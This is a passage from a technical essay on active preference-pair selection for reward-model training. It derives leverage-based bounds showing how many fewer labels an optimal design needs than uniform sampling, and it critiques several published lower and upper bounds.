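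The ellipsoid works better when the set of candidates is infinite or when the choice of pairs depends on earlier labels. It also needs no minimum on v(z), because the penalty on the length of θ keeps the estimate stable. Jun and colleagues note that adding such a penalty to their own method would also remove the minimum, but would introduce an extra factor of √d in the unsquared error.

### The exact factor between the two methods

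Either bound also applies to uniform sampling once the labelled pairs resemble the pool. The only important change is that the largest leverage is K instead of d. In the bound for a list, d log(N/δ)/n becomes K log(N/δ)/n, and in the ellipsoid bound d²/n becomes Kd/n. Dividing by the bound for the design gives the same factor in both cases:

(labels needed under uniform sampling) / (labels needed under the design) = K/d.

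The inverse, d/K, is the G-efficiency of uniform sampling. In the ten-pair pool it is 2/6.67, or 30%, so uniform sampling needs 3.3 times as many labels as the optimal design. Mixing the two kinds of bound would give a wrong factor. In the example with 100 features, applying the ellipsoid bound to uniform sampling and the bound for a list to the design would make the ratio about 7 times too large.

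In the pool of a thousand pairs with one unusual pair, the factor K/d is 1,000/2 = 500, and label counts give the same number. An optimal design gives half its labels to the unusual pair, so it needs 100 labels to collect 50 on that pair. Uniform sampling gives the pair one label in a thousand, so it needs 50,000, or 500 times as many. For the same number of labels, the squared error is 500 times smaller under the design and the unsquared error about 22 times smaller.

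The factor K/d is exact for worst-pair variance when all comparisons have the same curvature and the labelled pairs match the intended proportions. If the curvature varies between γ and 1/4, the true ratio can differ from K/d by a factor of up to 1/(4γ) in either direction, which is about 5.5 if reward differences reach 3. With small budgets, uniform sampling can also be worse than optimal design by more than K/d, because a random draw may miss a rare direction.

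A developer can compute the factor before collecting any labels, and without finding the optimal design:

1. Compute the pair feature vector z for every pair in the pool, and drop any direction in which no pair differs.
2. Average zzᵀ over the pool to get Σ, and invert it.
3. Compute zᵀΣ⁻¹z for every pair and take the largest value, K.
4. Divide K by d, the number of remaining dimensions.

Replacing K with its eigenvalue bound gives the cruder estimate L²/(dλmin), where L is the length of the longest pair feature vector.

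| Pool | K/d | L²/(dλmin) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, one of them unusual | 500 | 500 |
| Ten pairs | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Four pairs (±1, ±ε) with ε = 0.01 | 1 | about 5,000 |

The two numbers agree when the longest pair feature vector lies along the weakest direction of the pool, as in the pool with the unusual pair. In the four-pair pool, uniform sampling is already optimal, but the eigenvalue formula suggests that a design would save 99.98% of the labels. Both formulas require Σ, and computing the leverages from it takes little extra work, so a developer who has the features has no reason to rely on the eigenvalue.

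## When is the gap large, and what proves it?

The factor K/d is large when only a few pairs in the pool carry information about some direction. The extreme case is the pool with one unusual pair, where the factor is N/2 because no other pair carries information about the second weight. Adding common pairs to this pool therefore increases the worst-pair error under uniform sampling but doesn't change it under the optimal design.

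Suppose N = 1,000 and n = 2,000. Uniform sampling gives the rare pair 2 labels on average and misses it with probability (1 − 1/1,000)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135. One or two labels may not be enough either, because the maximum likelihood estimate of the second weight is finite only if the labels on the rare pair disagree. If the pair's two responses are equally good, uniform sampling has about a 40% chance of producing labels that disagree.

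The design assigns 1,000 labels to the rare pair, for a standard error of about 0.06. That leaves 1,000 labels for the common pairs to share instead of about 1,998, which doubles the variance of their predicted reward difference from 0.002 to 0.004.

### Why comparing two upper bounds proves no gap

An upper bound only limits how large an error can be, so the actual errors may be equal even when the bound for uniform sampling is higher than the bound for a design. In the four-pair pool, for example, uniform sampling is already optimal despite its much higher eigenvalue bound.

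Some papers compare only upper bounds. For example, *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) calls active selection an improvement because its error bound lacks a coverage term that appears in the bound for passively collected data. The improvement may be real, but proving it would require a lower bound on the error with passive data.

The large-sample variances show a gap of K/d, but only for the maximum likelihood estimate with many labels. Another estimator might do better, especially when labels are few. Ruling that out requires a lower bound on the error of uniform sampling that holds for every estimator, together with an upper bound on the error of the design.

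The lower bound that Scheid and colleagues prove serves a different purpose. For d ≥ 16 and n ≥ d², they show that for any method of choosing pairs there are a pool and a θ* with

regret ≥ d / (4e⁵√n).

The lower bound applies to both designs and uniform sampling. It limits how much anyone could improve on a design in the worst case, but it doesn't show that uniform sampling does worse. The constants in the lower and upper bounds also differ greatly. With d = 100 and n = 100,000, the lower bound is about 0.0005 and the upper bound is about 28.

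Han, Goyal and Ma prove a lower bound that holds for any estimator and depends on how the developer picks the pairs. However, it applies to a loss averaged over prompts, and only for budgets above a multiple of 1/λmin. In the pool with one rare pair, 1/λmin is N, so the bound doesn't cover the small budgets at which random sampling is most likely to miss that pair.

### A lower bound for any estimator

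A short argument proves the gap for the worst pair. Suppose n ≥ N and θ* is either (0, t) or (0, −t), with t = √(N/n). In both cases the responses in every common pair are equally good, so labels on common pairs are coin flips and only labels on the rare pair can help tell the cases apart. A labeller prefers the rare pair's first response with probability σ(t) in one case and σ(−t) in the other.

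The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how strongly a label favours the true case over the false one, on average, in units of log-likelihood. For one label on the rare pair it is

(σ(t) − σ(−t)) × t = t·tanh(t/2) ≤ t²/2.

Each random draw has a 1/N chance of picking the rare pair, so the total divergence of n labels is at most (n/N) × t²/2, which equals 1/2 for the chosen t.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality converts a small divergence into a lower bound on the probability of failure. For any event A, the probability of A in one case plus the probability of "not A" in the other is at least ½·exp(−KL). Inequalities of this kind are a standard tool for lower bounds on worst-case error, a use *On f-Divergences* (2018) also notes. Let A be the event that the estimated second weight is zero or negative. If θ* = (0, t), A means an error of at least t on the rare pair. If θ* = (0, −t), "not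 A" means an error of more than t. The two probabilities sum to at least ½·exp(−1/2), or about 0.30, so one of them is at least 0.15.

So for any estimator, there is a θ* for which uniform sampling has at least a 15% chance of giving the rare pair a squared error of at least N/n. The design gives the rare pair n/2 labels, and for large n the variance of its predicted reward difference is at most about 10/n. The ratio of the two methods' squared errors therefore grows in proportion to N.

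The constants in the proof are loose. It shows only that the expected squared error under uniform sampling is at least 0.15N/n, which is N/67 times the variance under the design, while the large-sample factor is N/2. In this small example we can also calculate the best achievable result directly. With N = 1,000 and n = 2,000, t is about 0.71, and labellers prefer the better response in the rare pair 67% of the time. The best rule is to go with the majority of the labels on that pair and to toss a coin if they tie. This rule picks the worse response about 33% of the time under uniform sampling, and with probability below 10⁻²⁶ under the design.

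The inequality also gives a minimum number of labels. Suppose the rare pair's reward difference is 1 or −1, and the developer wants a 99% chance of getting its sign right in either case. With N = 1,000, uniform sampling needs almost 7,000 labels, whatever the estimator. A design that gives half its labels to the rare pair needs at most 78, because a majority vote among 39 labels for that pair is enough. Uniform sampling therefore needs about 89 times as many labels, and neither count relies on a large-sample approximation.

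### The same argument in other pools

The same argument applies to other pools. Let z be the pair with the largest leverage K, and suppose θ* is either tΣ⁻¹z/K or its negative. The reward difference of z is then t or −t, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no other pair has a larger difference in absolute value. The squared difference averages t²/K over the pool, so the divergence from one random label averages at most t²/(2K). With t = √(K/n), the total over n labels is again at most 1/2.

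Therefore, for any pool and any n ≥ K, every estimator based on uniform sampling has at least a 15% chance of a squared error of K/n or more on pair z, for one of the two values of θ*. Under an optimal design, the variance for the same pair is at most about 5d/n, because the curvature is at least 0.197 when reward differences stay within 1. So the gap is indeed K/d, up to a constant factor. For a guarantee that covers all pairs at once, the design's bound also contains a logarithm of the pool size.

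### Budgets smaller than the pool

When n is below N, the value t = √(N/n) exceeds 1 and keeps growing as the budget shrinks, so the argument would need ever larger rewards. For these budgets it is simpler to look at the chance of missing the rare pair. With N = 1,000 and n ≤ 1,000, that chance is at least 37%. If the draw misses the pair, the labels do not depend on the second weight at all, and any estimator has to guess its sign. For one of the two signs the guess is wrong at least half the time. The probability of an error of t or more is therefore at least

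½(1 − 1/N)ⁿ,

which is at least 0.18 here. It holds for any t that the limits on the rewards allow.

With n = 100, uniform sampling misses the rare pair 90% of the time, so the chance of failure is at least 45%. The design gives the pair 50 labels, so the standard error of the predicted difference is about 0.28 if the two options are nearly evenly matched.

Uniform sampling's worst-pair error therefore stays at the level of a guess until the budget is about as large as the pool, after which it falls in proportion to √(N/n).

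### The lower bound of Das and colleagues

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove a lower bound for uniform sampling itself. Their pool has N prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always better. For N − 1 "good" prompts the pair feature vector is (1, 0). For the one "bad" prompt it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are

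θ* = α (1/2, √3/2).

In the plane, the two kinds of pair point 120° apart, and θ* lies halfway between them. The reward difference is α/2 for every prompt.

Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), which makes a labeller choose the worse response with probability exactly 1/N. The developer draws n prompts at random and fits θ by maximum likelihood, with the length of θ limited to α. The proof then has three steps:

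1. The draw misses the bad prompt with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ.
2. If it does, all n labels favour the better response, again with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. Both events happen together with probability at least 1 − 2n/N.
3. Such labels fit best when the first weight is as large as possible, so the estimate is (α, 0). For the bad prompt it predicts a reward difference of −α/2 instead of α/2. The model picks the worse response, and the loss is α/2.

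With N = 10,000 and n = 100, α is about 18.4. Uniform sampling then has at least a 98% chance of losing about 9.2 units of reward on the bad prompt.

A linear change of features turns this pool into the earlier one with a single rare pair, so the bad pair has leverage N and K/d is 5,000. Because the labels are almost certain to be right, a design needs only two, one on a good prompt and one on the bad prompt. If both favour the better response, which happens 99.98% of the time, each pair moves the estimate by the same amount in its own direction, and the estimate equals θ* exactly.

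The theorem is informative only when the budget n is far below the number of prompts N, because the probability it guarantees, 1 − 2n/N, reaches zero at n = N/2. Das and colleagues exclude larger budgets, reasoning that a developer with more than N labels could label every prompt. A developer who works through the pool in order could do so, but N random draws still miss the bad prompt about 37% of the time. The loss also stays constant only if the pool grows with the budget. In a fixed pool, the error of uniform sampling eventually goes to zero.

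The rewards grow with the pool as well. At N = 10,000, labellers would make one mistake in 10,000 comparisons, which is unrealistic for human judgements of text. The proof uses these nearly error-free labels to force the estimate to (α, 0). If the labels on the good prompts were mixed, the likelihood could determine the first weight but not the second.

The growth is avoidable, however. The weight vector α(1/2, −√3/2) produces the same label probabilities as θ* on the good prompts but reverses the preference on the bad one. If the draw misses the bad prompt, no estimator can tell the two vectors apart. With N = 10,000 and n = 100, any estimator therefore picks the worse response on the bad prompt with probability at least 49.5% for one of the two vectors. This holds for every α, so the loss is at least 1 even with moderate rewards at α = 2.

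The largest limitation is that Das and colleagues measure loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the loss in their example is α/(2N), or about 0.0009. Zhao and Jun object that this measure depends only on the worst case and ignores how hard a particular pool is. They also object that it depends only on the top choice, so a reward model that ranks the best of three responses first has zero loss even if it swaps the other two. This second objection doesn't affect an example with two responses per prompt, but the first does, because the result depends entirely on how much one prompt in 10,000 matters.

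### What the active method guarantees on the same pool

To improve on uniform sampling, Das and colleagues propose an adaptive method, Active Preference Optimization (APO). Before each label, APO refits θ and computes the matrix H = λI + Σσ′(z·θ̂)zzᵀ, where the sum runs over the pairs labelled so far and λ is small. It then requests a label for the prompt and pair with the largest uncertainty, √(zᵀH⁻¹z). At the end, APO averages all its estimates of θ and uses the average to choose a response for each prompt.

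Since APO always labels the most uncertain pair, the uncertainty of any other pair is no larger than that of the pair it labels. A standard result on sums of leverages then limits how long the uncertainty can stay high. Das and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on the worst prompt is at most

C S^(3/2) √( (d log(Sn/d) + log(n/δ)) × log(1 + n/(λκd)) × κd/n ).

C is an unspecified constant, S is the limit on the length of θ, and κ is the largest value of 1/σ′. Ignoring S and logarithmic factors, the bound is of order d√(κ/n). Earlier work by Mehta and colleagues had κ in place of √κ. Das and colleagues believe that √κ is necessary when one measures the loss in rewards instead of preference probabilities.

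This guarantee is vacuous on their own hard pool. S must be at least α, and a reward difference of α gives κ = 1/σ′(α), which is about N², or 10⁸ for N = 10,000. With n = 100, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the bound is about 430,000, but the loss on any prompt can't exceed 9.2, whichever responses are chosen. Bringing the bound below 9.2 would take tens of trillions of labels.

The guarantee also requires the entries of θ* to sum to zero, and those of α(1/2, √3/2) do not. With only two features, that condition would restrict the weights to a single line, so labels on the good prompts alone would determine the preference on the bad one. Adding a third feature would fix this, but the size of κ would still be a problem.

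The two theorems therefore do not prove a gap between uniform sampling and APO on this pool, even though APO's selection rule shows that the gap exists. At the start all pairs are equally uncertain, so APO may label a good prompt first. That label reduces the uncertainty of every good prompt more than it reduces the bad prompt's, so APO labels the bad prompt second.

### Two groups joined by one comparison

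The gap can also be large when no direction is as rare as one pair in a thousand. Suppose 20 items, each with its own unknown reward, are split into two groups of 10. Every pair within a group can be compared, but only one pair across the groups can. The graph of possible comparisons then has 45 pairs in each group and one linking pair, for 91 in total. Since only differences between the 20 rewards matter, d is 19.

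A comparison graph can be treated as an electrical network in which each pair is a wire whose conductance is its share of the labels. The leverage of a pair is then the effective resistance between its two items, which is the resistance of the whole network measured between those two points. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, use this correspondence to bound the error for every pair of items in a large graph. The leading term of their bound is the square root of the effective resistance times a logarithm. A second term depends on how well connected the whole graph is, and it shrinks faster as the number of labels grows.

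Under uniform sampling, every wire has conductance 1/91. The link is the only route between the groups, so its leverage is 91. Within a group, current can also flow through the other eight items, which lowers each wire's leverage to 18.2. The largest leverage under an optimal design is 19, so the largest under uniform sampling is greater by a factor of 91/19, or about 4.8.

The optimal design gives 1/19 of the labels to the link and 1/95 to each of the other pairs. With 1,900 labels, that means 100 on the link and 20 on each of the rest, whereas uniform sampling gives every pair about 21. Moving about 79 labels, or 4% of the budget, is enough to divide the worst-pair variance by 4.8. With m items in each group the factor is

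(m² − m + 1) / (2m − 1),

or roughly m/2 when m is large. It reaches about 50 for groups of 100.

These leverages only concern pairs in the pool. A typical comparison between items in different groups is not in the pool, and its predicted difference combines the errors along a path through the link. If neither item is at an end of the link, the variances along the path add up to 127.4/n under uniform sampling and 57/n under the design, up to curvature, so the design reduces the variance by a factor of 2.2.

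*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies how the shape of the graph affects the parameter error, which here is the total squared error in the item rewards. Its "barbell" graph is the two-group graph. The paper shows that with M items in total and labels spread evenly over the barbell's pairs, the best achievable parameter error is between order M³/n and order M⁴/n. If all pairs of items are available, it is of order M²/n. In simulations that drew pairs uniformly at random from each graph, the barbell had some of the largest errors.

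Shah and colleagues conjectured that the exact rate depends on the sum of the inverses of the nonzero eigenvalues. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) later proved in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that, with many comparisons per pair, the best achievable relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors. This supports the conjecture, because the average effective resistance over all pairs of items is proportional to the same sum. For the barbell, the sum is of order M³, which puts the error near the lower end of the range. The sum can be calculated for specific graphs, and for close contests the parameter error is about 4/n times the value in the table.

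| Items per group | Two groups, uniform sampling | Two groups, optimal design | All pairs of the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 701 | 352 | 181 |
| 100 | 524,456 | 39,502 | 19,801 |

With 100 items per group, uniform sampling from the two-group graph gives about 26 times the parameter error of a graph with all pairs. The optimal design gives only twice the error of the all-pairs graph, although it uses the same single link. Most of the extra error under uniform sampling therefore comes from how rarely it labels the link.

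A poor graph does not always leave room for a better design, though. Shah and colleagues also find that a path, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, has a parameter error of at least order M³/n. A path has M − 1 pairs and M − 1 dimensions, and under uniform sampling every pair has leverage M − 1, which is optimal. The parameter error is large because errors add up between distant items, and no reallocation of labels along the path can reduce the worst-pair variance.

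## Which pools leave almost nothing to gain?

Uniform sampling is optimal for the worst pair exactly when all pairs in the pool have the same leverage. Each leverage then equals d, the smallest maximum leverage that any design can achieve. If any pair has a leverage above d, some design does better by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, but the improvement may be small. For example, if the largest leverage K is 1.5d, the best design saves a third of the labels.

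The same quantity is called coherence in numerical linear algebra. In *Quadrature Sampling of Parametric Models with Bi-fidelity Boosting*, Cheng, Malik and colleagues (2022) scale it to equal K/N, which lies between d/N and 1 and reaches its minimum when all leverages are equal. So K is at most N, and the factor K/d is at most N/d. For example, a pool of 5,000 pairs with 4,096 features can't have a factor above 1.22, whichever pairs it contains.

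Symmetry often makes leverages equal. Suppose that for any two pairs in the pool, some linear change of features turns one into the other and only reorders the pool. Linear changes of features do not change leverages, so the two pairs have the same leverage. This explains why the four-pair pool (±1, ±ε) has no gap for any ε.

### All pairs among m items

Suppose there are m items, each with its own unknown reward, and the pool contains every pair of them. The pair feature vector has a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. Since comparisons reveal only differences, we can require the rewards to sum to zero, as Han and colleagues do for the responses to each prompt. That leaves d = m − 1 dimensions, and within them the covariance is

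Σ = (2/(m − 1)) I,

where I is the identity matrix. Every z has squared length 2, so every leverage is 2 divided by 2/(m − 1), which is m − 1 = d. A design has nothing to improve.

The minimum eigenvalue is still small, at 0.02 with 101 items, but no design can make it larger. Every pair has squared length 2, so the eigenvalues of V(π) add up to 2 under every design. That total is spread over 100 dimensions, so the smallest eigenvalue can't be above 0.02. It is low only because each comparison involves two of the 101 items. The gap in the two-group graph comes from the missing pairs between the groups, and it disappears once the pool includes them.

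The result extends to many prompts. Suppose there are P prompts with k responses each, every response has its own reward, and the pool contains all pairs within each prompt. Then every leverage is P(k − 1), which again equals d. Unequal numbers of responses create a gap. If half the prompts have two responses and half have eight, a draw from all pairs picks a two-response prompt once in 29 times, and K/d is about 3.6. Drawing the two-response prompts more often would remove this gap without any matrix calculations.

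Uniform sampling can still fall short when all leverages are equal, for two reasons. First, with a small budget, random draws may leave some items out. For 101 items, about 380 random labels give a 95% chance of linking all the items through comparisons, while a hand-picked list can link them with 100. Second, the equal-leverage result covers only the error on the worst pair. In simulations by Han and colleagues, uniform sampling over all item pairs needed more labels than their design to produce an equally good final policy, meaning the trained model's distribution over responses. Their loss weights some reward errors more than others, so equal precision for every pair is not the best goal.

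### Corners of a hypercube

The next pool contains all pairs of corners of a hypercube. Each corner is a response with d features, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d. Two random corners differ in half their features on average, and each difference is ±2/√d, so the covariance is (2/d)I. A pair that differs in h features has leverage 2h. Opposite corners have the largest leverage, 2d, so the factor K/d is 2.

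The optimal design compares only opposite corners, and compares each such pair equally often. Every label then carries information about all d features, whereas a label on a random pair carries information on only about half of them. The covariance doubles to (4/d)I, which halves the variance for every pair in the pool.

A factor of 2 is useful if labels are expensive, but it does not grow with d, and it requires a pool that includes opposite corners. In a smaller pool of 100,000 random pairs with 1,000 features, no pair differs in more than about 576 features, so K/d is only about 1.15.

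### The lower bound of Scheid and colleagues

Scheid and colleagues also use the hypercube to prove their lower bound, a regret of at least d/(4e⁵√n) however the pairs are chosen. In the proof, all corners are responses to a single prompt, and each entry of θ* is ±√(d/n). The best response is the corner whose signs match those of θ*, so finding it means guessing d signs.

1. Take two versions of θ* that differ only in the sign of one entry. For any pair of corners, the reward differences under the two versions are at most 4/√n apart.
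2. One label therefore provides very little evidence about that sign. Scheid and colleagues bound the total KL divergence from all n labels by 5.
3. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the probabilities of getting the sign wrong in the two versions add up to at least e⁻⁵/2.
4. Averaging over all possible θ* shows that for at least one of them, the expected number of wrong signs is at least de⁻⁵/4. Each wrong sign costs at least 1/√n in reward.

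The theorem assumes n ≥ d², which keeps the length of θ* at or below one. It also assumes d ≥ 16, but these steps don't use that. The bound of 5 in the second step relies on reward differences of at most 1/2, which in this example requires n ≥ 16d², a stronger condition than the theorem assumes. But the divergence of one label is at most an eighth of the squared change in the reward difference, so the total is at most 2 for every n. The theorem therefore holds under its stated assumptions, with e² in place of e⁵. A wrong sign also contributes 2/√n rather than 1/√n, which increases the bound by another factor of 2.

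The argument does not depend on how the pairs were chosen. Uniform sampling achieves the rate d/√n on the hypercube, so showing that it is worse than a design would require a pool where it does not.

With many labels and close contests, the estimate of each weight has variance 2d/n under uniform sampling and d/n under the design. The weights have size √(d/n), so the estimated sign of a weight is wrong about 24% of the time under uniform sampling and about 16% under the design. The table gives the resulting expected regret for d = 100 and n = 100,000.

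| Method or bound | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| Guessing every sign without any labels | 0.32 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.15 |
| Optimal design | 0.10 |
| Lower bound with the improved constants | 0.021 |
| Lower bound as published | 0.0005 |

Uniform sampling has about 1.5 times the regret of the design. This ratio does not grow with d or n, so both methods have regret of order d/√n. Even guessing has regret of this order, because the proof makes the rewards so small that an error adds little regret. Larger weights don't increase uniform sampling's regret much on this pool either. As long as contests are close, its expected regret stays below about 0.48d/√n for every θ*, because larger weights make wrong signs add more regret but also occur less often.

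Zhao and Jun object to worst-case guarantees of this kind. They replace the largest leverage with the largest ratio of a pair's standard deviation to the size of its true reward difference. By that criterion, optimal design can still improve greatly on uniform sampling when all pairs have equal leverage.

Suppose 100 pairs each test a different feature, and the reward difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. All leverages are 100, so uniform sampling is G-optimal. But the last pair, a near tie, needs about 100 times as many labels as any other pair before its sign is clear. Giving it about half the labels would reduce the total needed roughly 50-fold. However, the developer can't know in advance which pair is the near tie, so only methods that learn from earlier labels can achieve this reduction.

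### A Gaussian pool

The gap can be small even when the pool is not symmetric. Suppose the pair feature vectors are random draws from a d-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the pool is much larger than d. The leverage zᵀΣ⁻¹z of a pair with feature vector z then follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d independent squared standard normal variables. This distribution is the same for every Σ.

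A standard tail bound says that a chi-squared variable exceeds d + 2√(dx) + 2x with probability at most e⁻ˣ. Setting x = log N means that on average at most one of the N pairs exceeds this level, so

K/d ≤ 1 + 2√(log N / d) + 2 log N / d, approximately.

The table shows this bound for a pool of 100,000 pairs, next to the level that a single pair exceeds with probability exactly 1 in 100,000.

| Features (d) | Bound on K/d | Level exceeded by 1 pair in 100,000 |
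|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 4,096 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

The factor shrinks as d grows because the leverage is then a sum of more independent terms, so it stays closer to its average. With 1,000 features, the best design would save at most about a fifth of the labels.

The eigenvalue formula L²/(dλmin) can be far too high for these pools. In one example, 999 of the 1,000 eigenvalues of Σ equal 1 and the last equals one millionth. The formula gives a factor of about 1.2 million, while the true factor is about 1.2. Nearly all pairs have only a small component in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, so a random draw covers that direction about as well as any selection could.

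A rare feature causes a serious gap between uniform sampling and optimal design only if it appears in far fewer than one in d pairs. Suppose one feature is zero in most pairs and ±1 in a share p of them, while the other d − 1 features are well spread. A pair with the rare feature then has a leverage of about d − 1 + 1/p. With d = 1,000, that is 1,099 (1.1 times d) when p = 1% and 10,999 (11 times d) when p = 0.01%.

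### Leverage in real embeddings

A real pool may resemble the Gaussian pool or the one with a rare feature, depending on its embeddings, the feature vectors that a language model or reward model computes for each response. Published measurements mostly describe the embeddings' eigenvalues. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that the eigenvalues of language models' last-layer representations roughly follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α) for some α > 0.

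Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, measured the covariance of differences between responses using a general-purpose text encoder with 4,096 features. Their figures imply that the 15 strongest directions account for about 43% of the variance. If all directions were equally strong, 15 would account for 0.4%. However, the two responses in a pair could come from anywhere in the collection, and responses to the same prompt may differ in other ways.

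The data closest to reward modelling come from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They took about 550,000 labelled pairs, subtracted the features of the rejected response from those of the preferred one, and found the directions in which these differences vary most. When they used these directions to adapt a reward model to new users, performance stopped improving after about 100. The model's features have 2,048 dimensions, so most directions added little.

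Uneven eigenvalues like these make λmin small but do not determine the leverages. If the eigenvalues of a 4,096-dimensional covariance fall as 1/i², the eigenvalue formula gives a factor of at least 6,700. But a Gaussian pool of 100,000 pairs with the same eigenvalues has a factor of about 1.1.

The gain depends on whether a few pairs stand out from the rest, and there is little evidence on whether they do. *RAPTOR* (2026), a study of linear classifiers trained on language-model embeddings, describes real embeddings as correlated and non-Gaussian. Correlation has no effect on leverages, but a non-Gaussian distribution can have more extreme pairs. The study also found that a theory based on Gaussian data predicts the main trend in accuracy as the number of examples grows, but accuracy is an average over many examples, so this is weak evidence about the most extreme pair. No one appears to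 have published measured leverages for response pairs in a reward model's feature space.

The size of the pool still limits leverage, which cannot exceed P(k − 1) for P prompts with k responses each. Leverage reaches this limit when every response has its own reward, and describing the rewards with fewer features can only lower it. Scheid and colleagues put the usual number of prompts between 1,000 and 100,000. With two responses per prompt and 4,096 features, K/d is therefore at most 24 for 100,000 prompts and 2.4 for 10,000. With 12 responses to each of the 100,000 prompts, the limit rises to 269.

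Reducing the number of features raises the limit as well. If a developer keeps only 100 directions, the factor for 100,000 two-response prompts could be anything from 1 to 1,000, though for a Gaussian pool it would be at most about 1.9. Computing all the leverages would determine the factor for a given pool. Even with 4,096 features and 100,000 pairs, this takes only a few trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

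## Does the gap remain when error is averaged over comparisons?

When error is averaged over the pool, the gap of K/d between uniform sampling and a G-optimal design mostly disappears. A rare pair can have a very uncertain reward difference, but its weight in the average is correspondingly small. A design built for average error can still beat uniform sampling by at most K/d, and usually by much less.

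### The average leverage under each method

For large n and equal curvature, the variance for each pair is its leverage divided by n, times 4 if all contests are close. The factor of 4 cancels in comparisons between methods, so it is left out here. The average error over the pool is then the average leverage divided by n. Since zᵀAz equals the trace of Azzᵀ for any matrix A, the average leverage under a design π is

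(1/N) Σ zᵀV(π)⁻¹z = trace(V(π)⁻¹Σ).

Under uniform sampling V(π) is Σ itself, so the trace is again d, and the average error is about d/n, however small λmin is.

Under a G-optimal design no leverage exceeds d, so the average error is at most d/n to leading order. It often equals d/n. Every pair the design labels has leverage d, so the average leverage is also d if the design labels every kind of pair. In the pool of a thousand pairs with one unusual pair, for example, the design cuts the unusual pair's variance from 1,000/n to 2/n but raises that of the 999 common pairs from about 1/n to 2/n, so the average stays at 2/n.

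A G-optimal design lowers the average error only if it leaves out pairs that have leverage below d under that design. On the hypercube, it includes only pairs of opposite corners. A typical pair of corners differs in half the features and has leverage d/2, so the average error is about d/(2n), half that of uniform sampling.

### Log-loss on new comparisons

The excess log-loss is the expected log-loss of θ̂ on a new comparison from the pool, minus that of θ*. Near θ* it is about ½eᵀHe, where H is the curvature-weighted covariance of the pool. Under uniform sampling the error e has covariance H⁻¹/n for large n, so the excess log-loss averages

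trace(H⁻¹H) / (2n) = d/(2n).

For excess log-loss, the curvature cancels along with the eigenvalues. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, state that 2n times the excess log-loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. With 100 features and 10,000 labels, the limit's mean corresponds to an excess of 0.005. This limit requires a well-specified model, meaning that some θ reproduces the true preference probabilities, and is different otherwise.

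For normally distributed features, Chardon and colleagues also show how many labels are enough to reach this rate. Let B be the standard deviation of the reward differences, or e ≈ 2.72 if that is larger. If n is at least a constant times B(d + log(1/δ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ, a finite estimate exists and its excess log-loss is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. Doubling large reward differences therefore only doubles this number of labels. Other feature distributions can require many more labels, and the number can grow exponentially with B even when the features have light tails.

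### Exact results for linear regression

For finite n, uneven leverages raise the average error of uniform sampling. Mourtada (2020), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, calculates the effect when each label is a number with noise variance σ² (this σ is not the logistic function). The minimax risk is the lowest expected average error that any estimator can guarantee for every θ*. Ordinary least squares attains it if the risk is finite.

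To express the risk through leverages, draw n + 1 feature vectors at random and let S be the sum of zzᵀ over all of them. For the last vector drawn, let ℓ = zᵀS⁻¹z, which lies between 0 and 1. The minimax risk is

σ² E[ ℓ / (1 − ℓ) ].

The n + 1 values of ℓ sum to d, so their mean is d/(n + 1). The function x/(1 − x) curves upwards, so for a given mean its expected value is smallest when all the values are equal. This gives a lower bound for every feature distribution:

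risk ≥ σ²d / (n − d + 1).

Normally distributed features are almost the easiest case, because their risk of σ²d/(n − d − 1) is close to σ²d/(n − d + 1), the lower bound for any feature distribution. With d = 100 and n = 1,000, the risk is 0.1112σ² and the lower bound is 0.1110σ², while the simple formula σ²d/n gives 0.1σ².

Mourtada also proves that the risk is (1 + o(1))σ²d/n as d/n goes to zero, under two conditions. The first is a small-ball condition, which limits how often z·u can be close to zero. For every direction u and every t > 0, the probability that |z·u| is at most t times its root mean square must be at most (Ct)^α, for fixed C and α. On its own this gives only a constant times σ²d/n. The second condition is that the mean squared leverage is at most κd² for a fixed κ. The risk is then at most

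(σ²d/n)(1 + 8C′κd/n), with C′ = 3C⁴e^(1 + 9/α).

Since C is at least 1 and α is at most 1, the factor 8C′ is more than 500,000. The theorem therefore establishes the limit but is not useful for setting a label budget.

A finite pool with two or more features always violates the small-ball condition. Mourtada calls a distribution degenerate if some hyperplane through the origin has positive probability. All n draws can then fall in that hyperplane and give no information about θ* in the perpendicular direction. Since θ* can be arbitrarily large, the minimax risk is infinite. In a finite pool, any single pair lies in such a hyperplane, and uniform sampling could draw that pair every time. The chance that all draws fall in one hyperplane is usually negligible, but in the pool with one unusual pair, all the common pairs share a hyperplane, so this happens whenever uniform sampling misses the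 unusual pair.

The risk is infinite only because the rewards are unbounded. The K log d requirement from Chen and Price also concerns average error with unbounded rewards.

Limiting the size of reward differences removes most of the problem of missed directions. Suppose the pairs point along d orthogonal directions, no reward difference exceeds R, and the estimate is zero in any direction without labels. If a direction makes up a share p of the pool, n uniform draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which adds at most R²p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected average error. This bound is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is below 0.37R²/n. It stays small because uniform sampling is unlikely to miss a direction common enough to affect the average much.

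### The design that minimises average error

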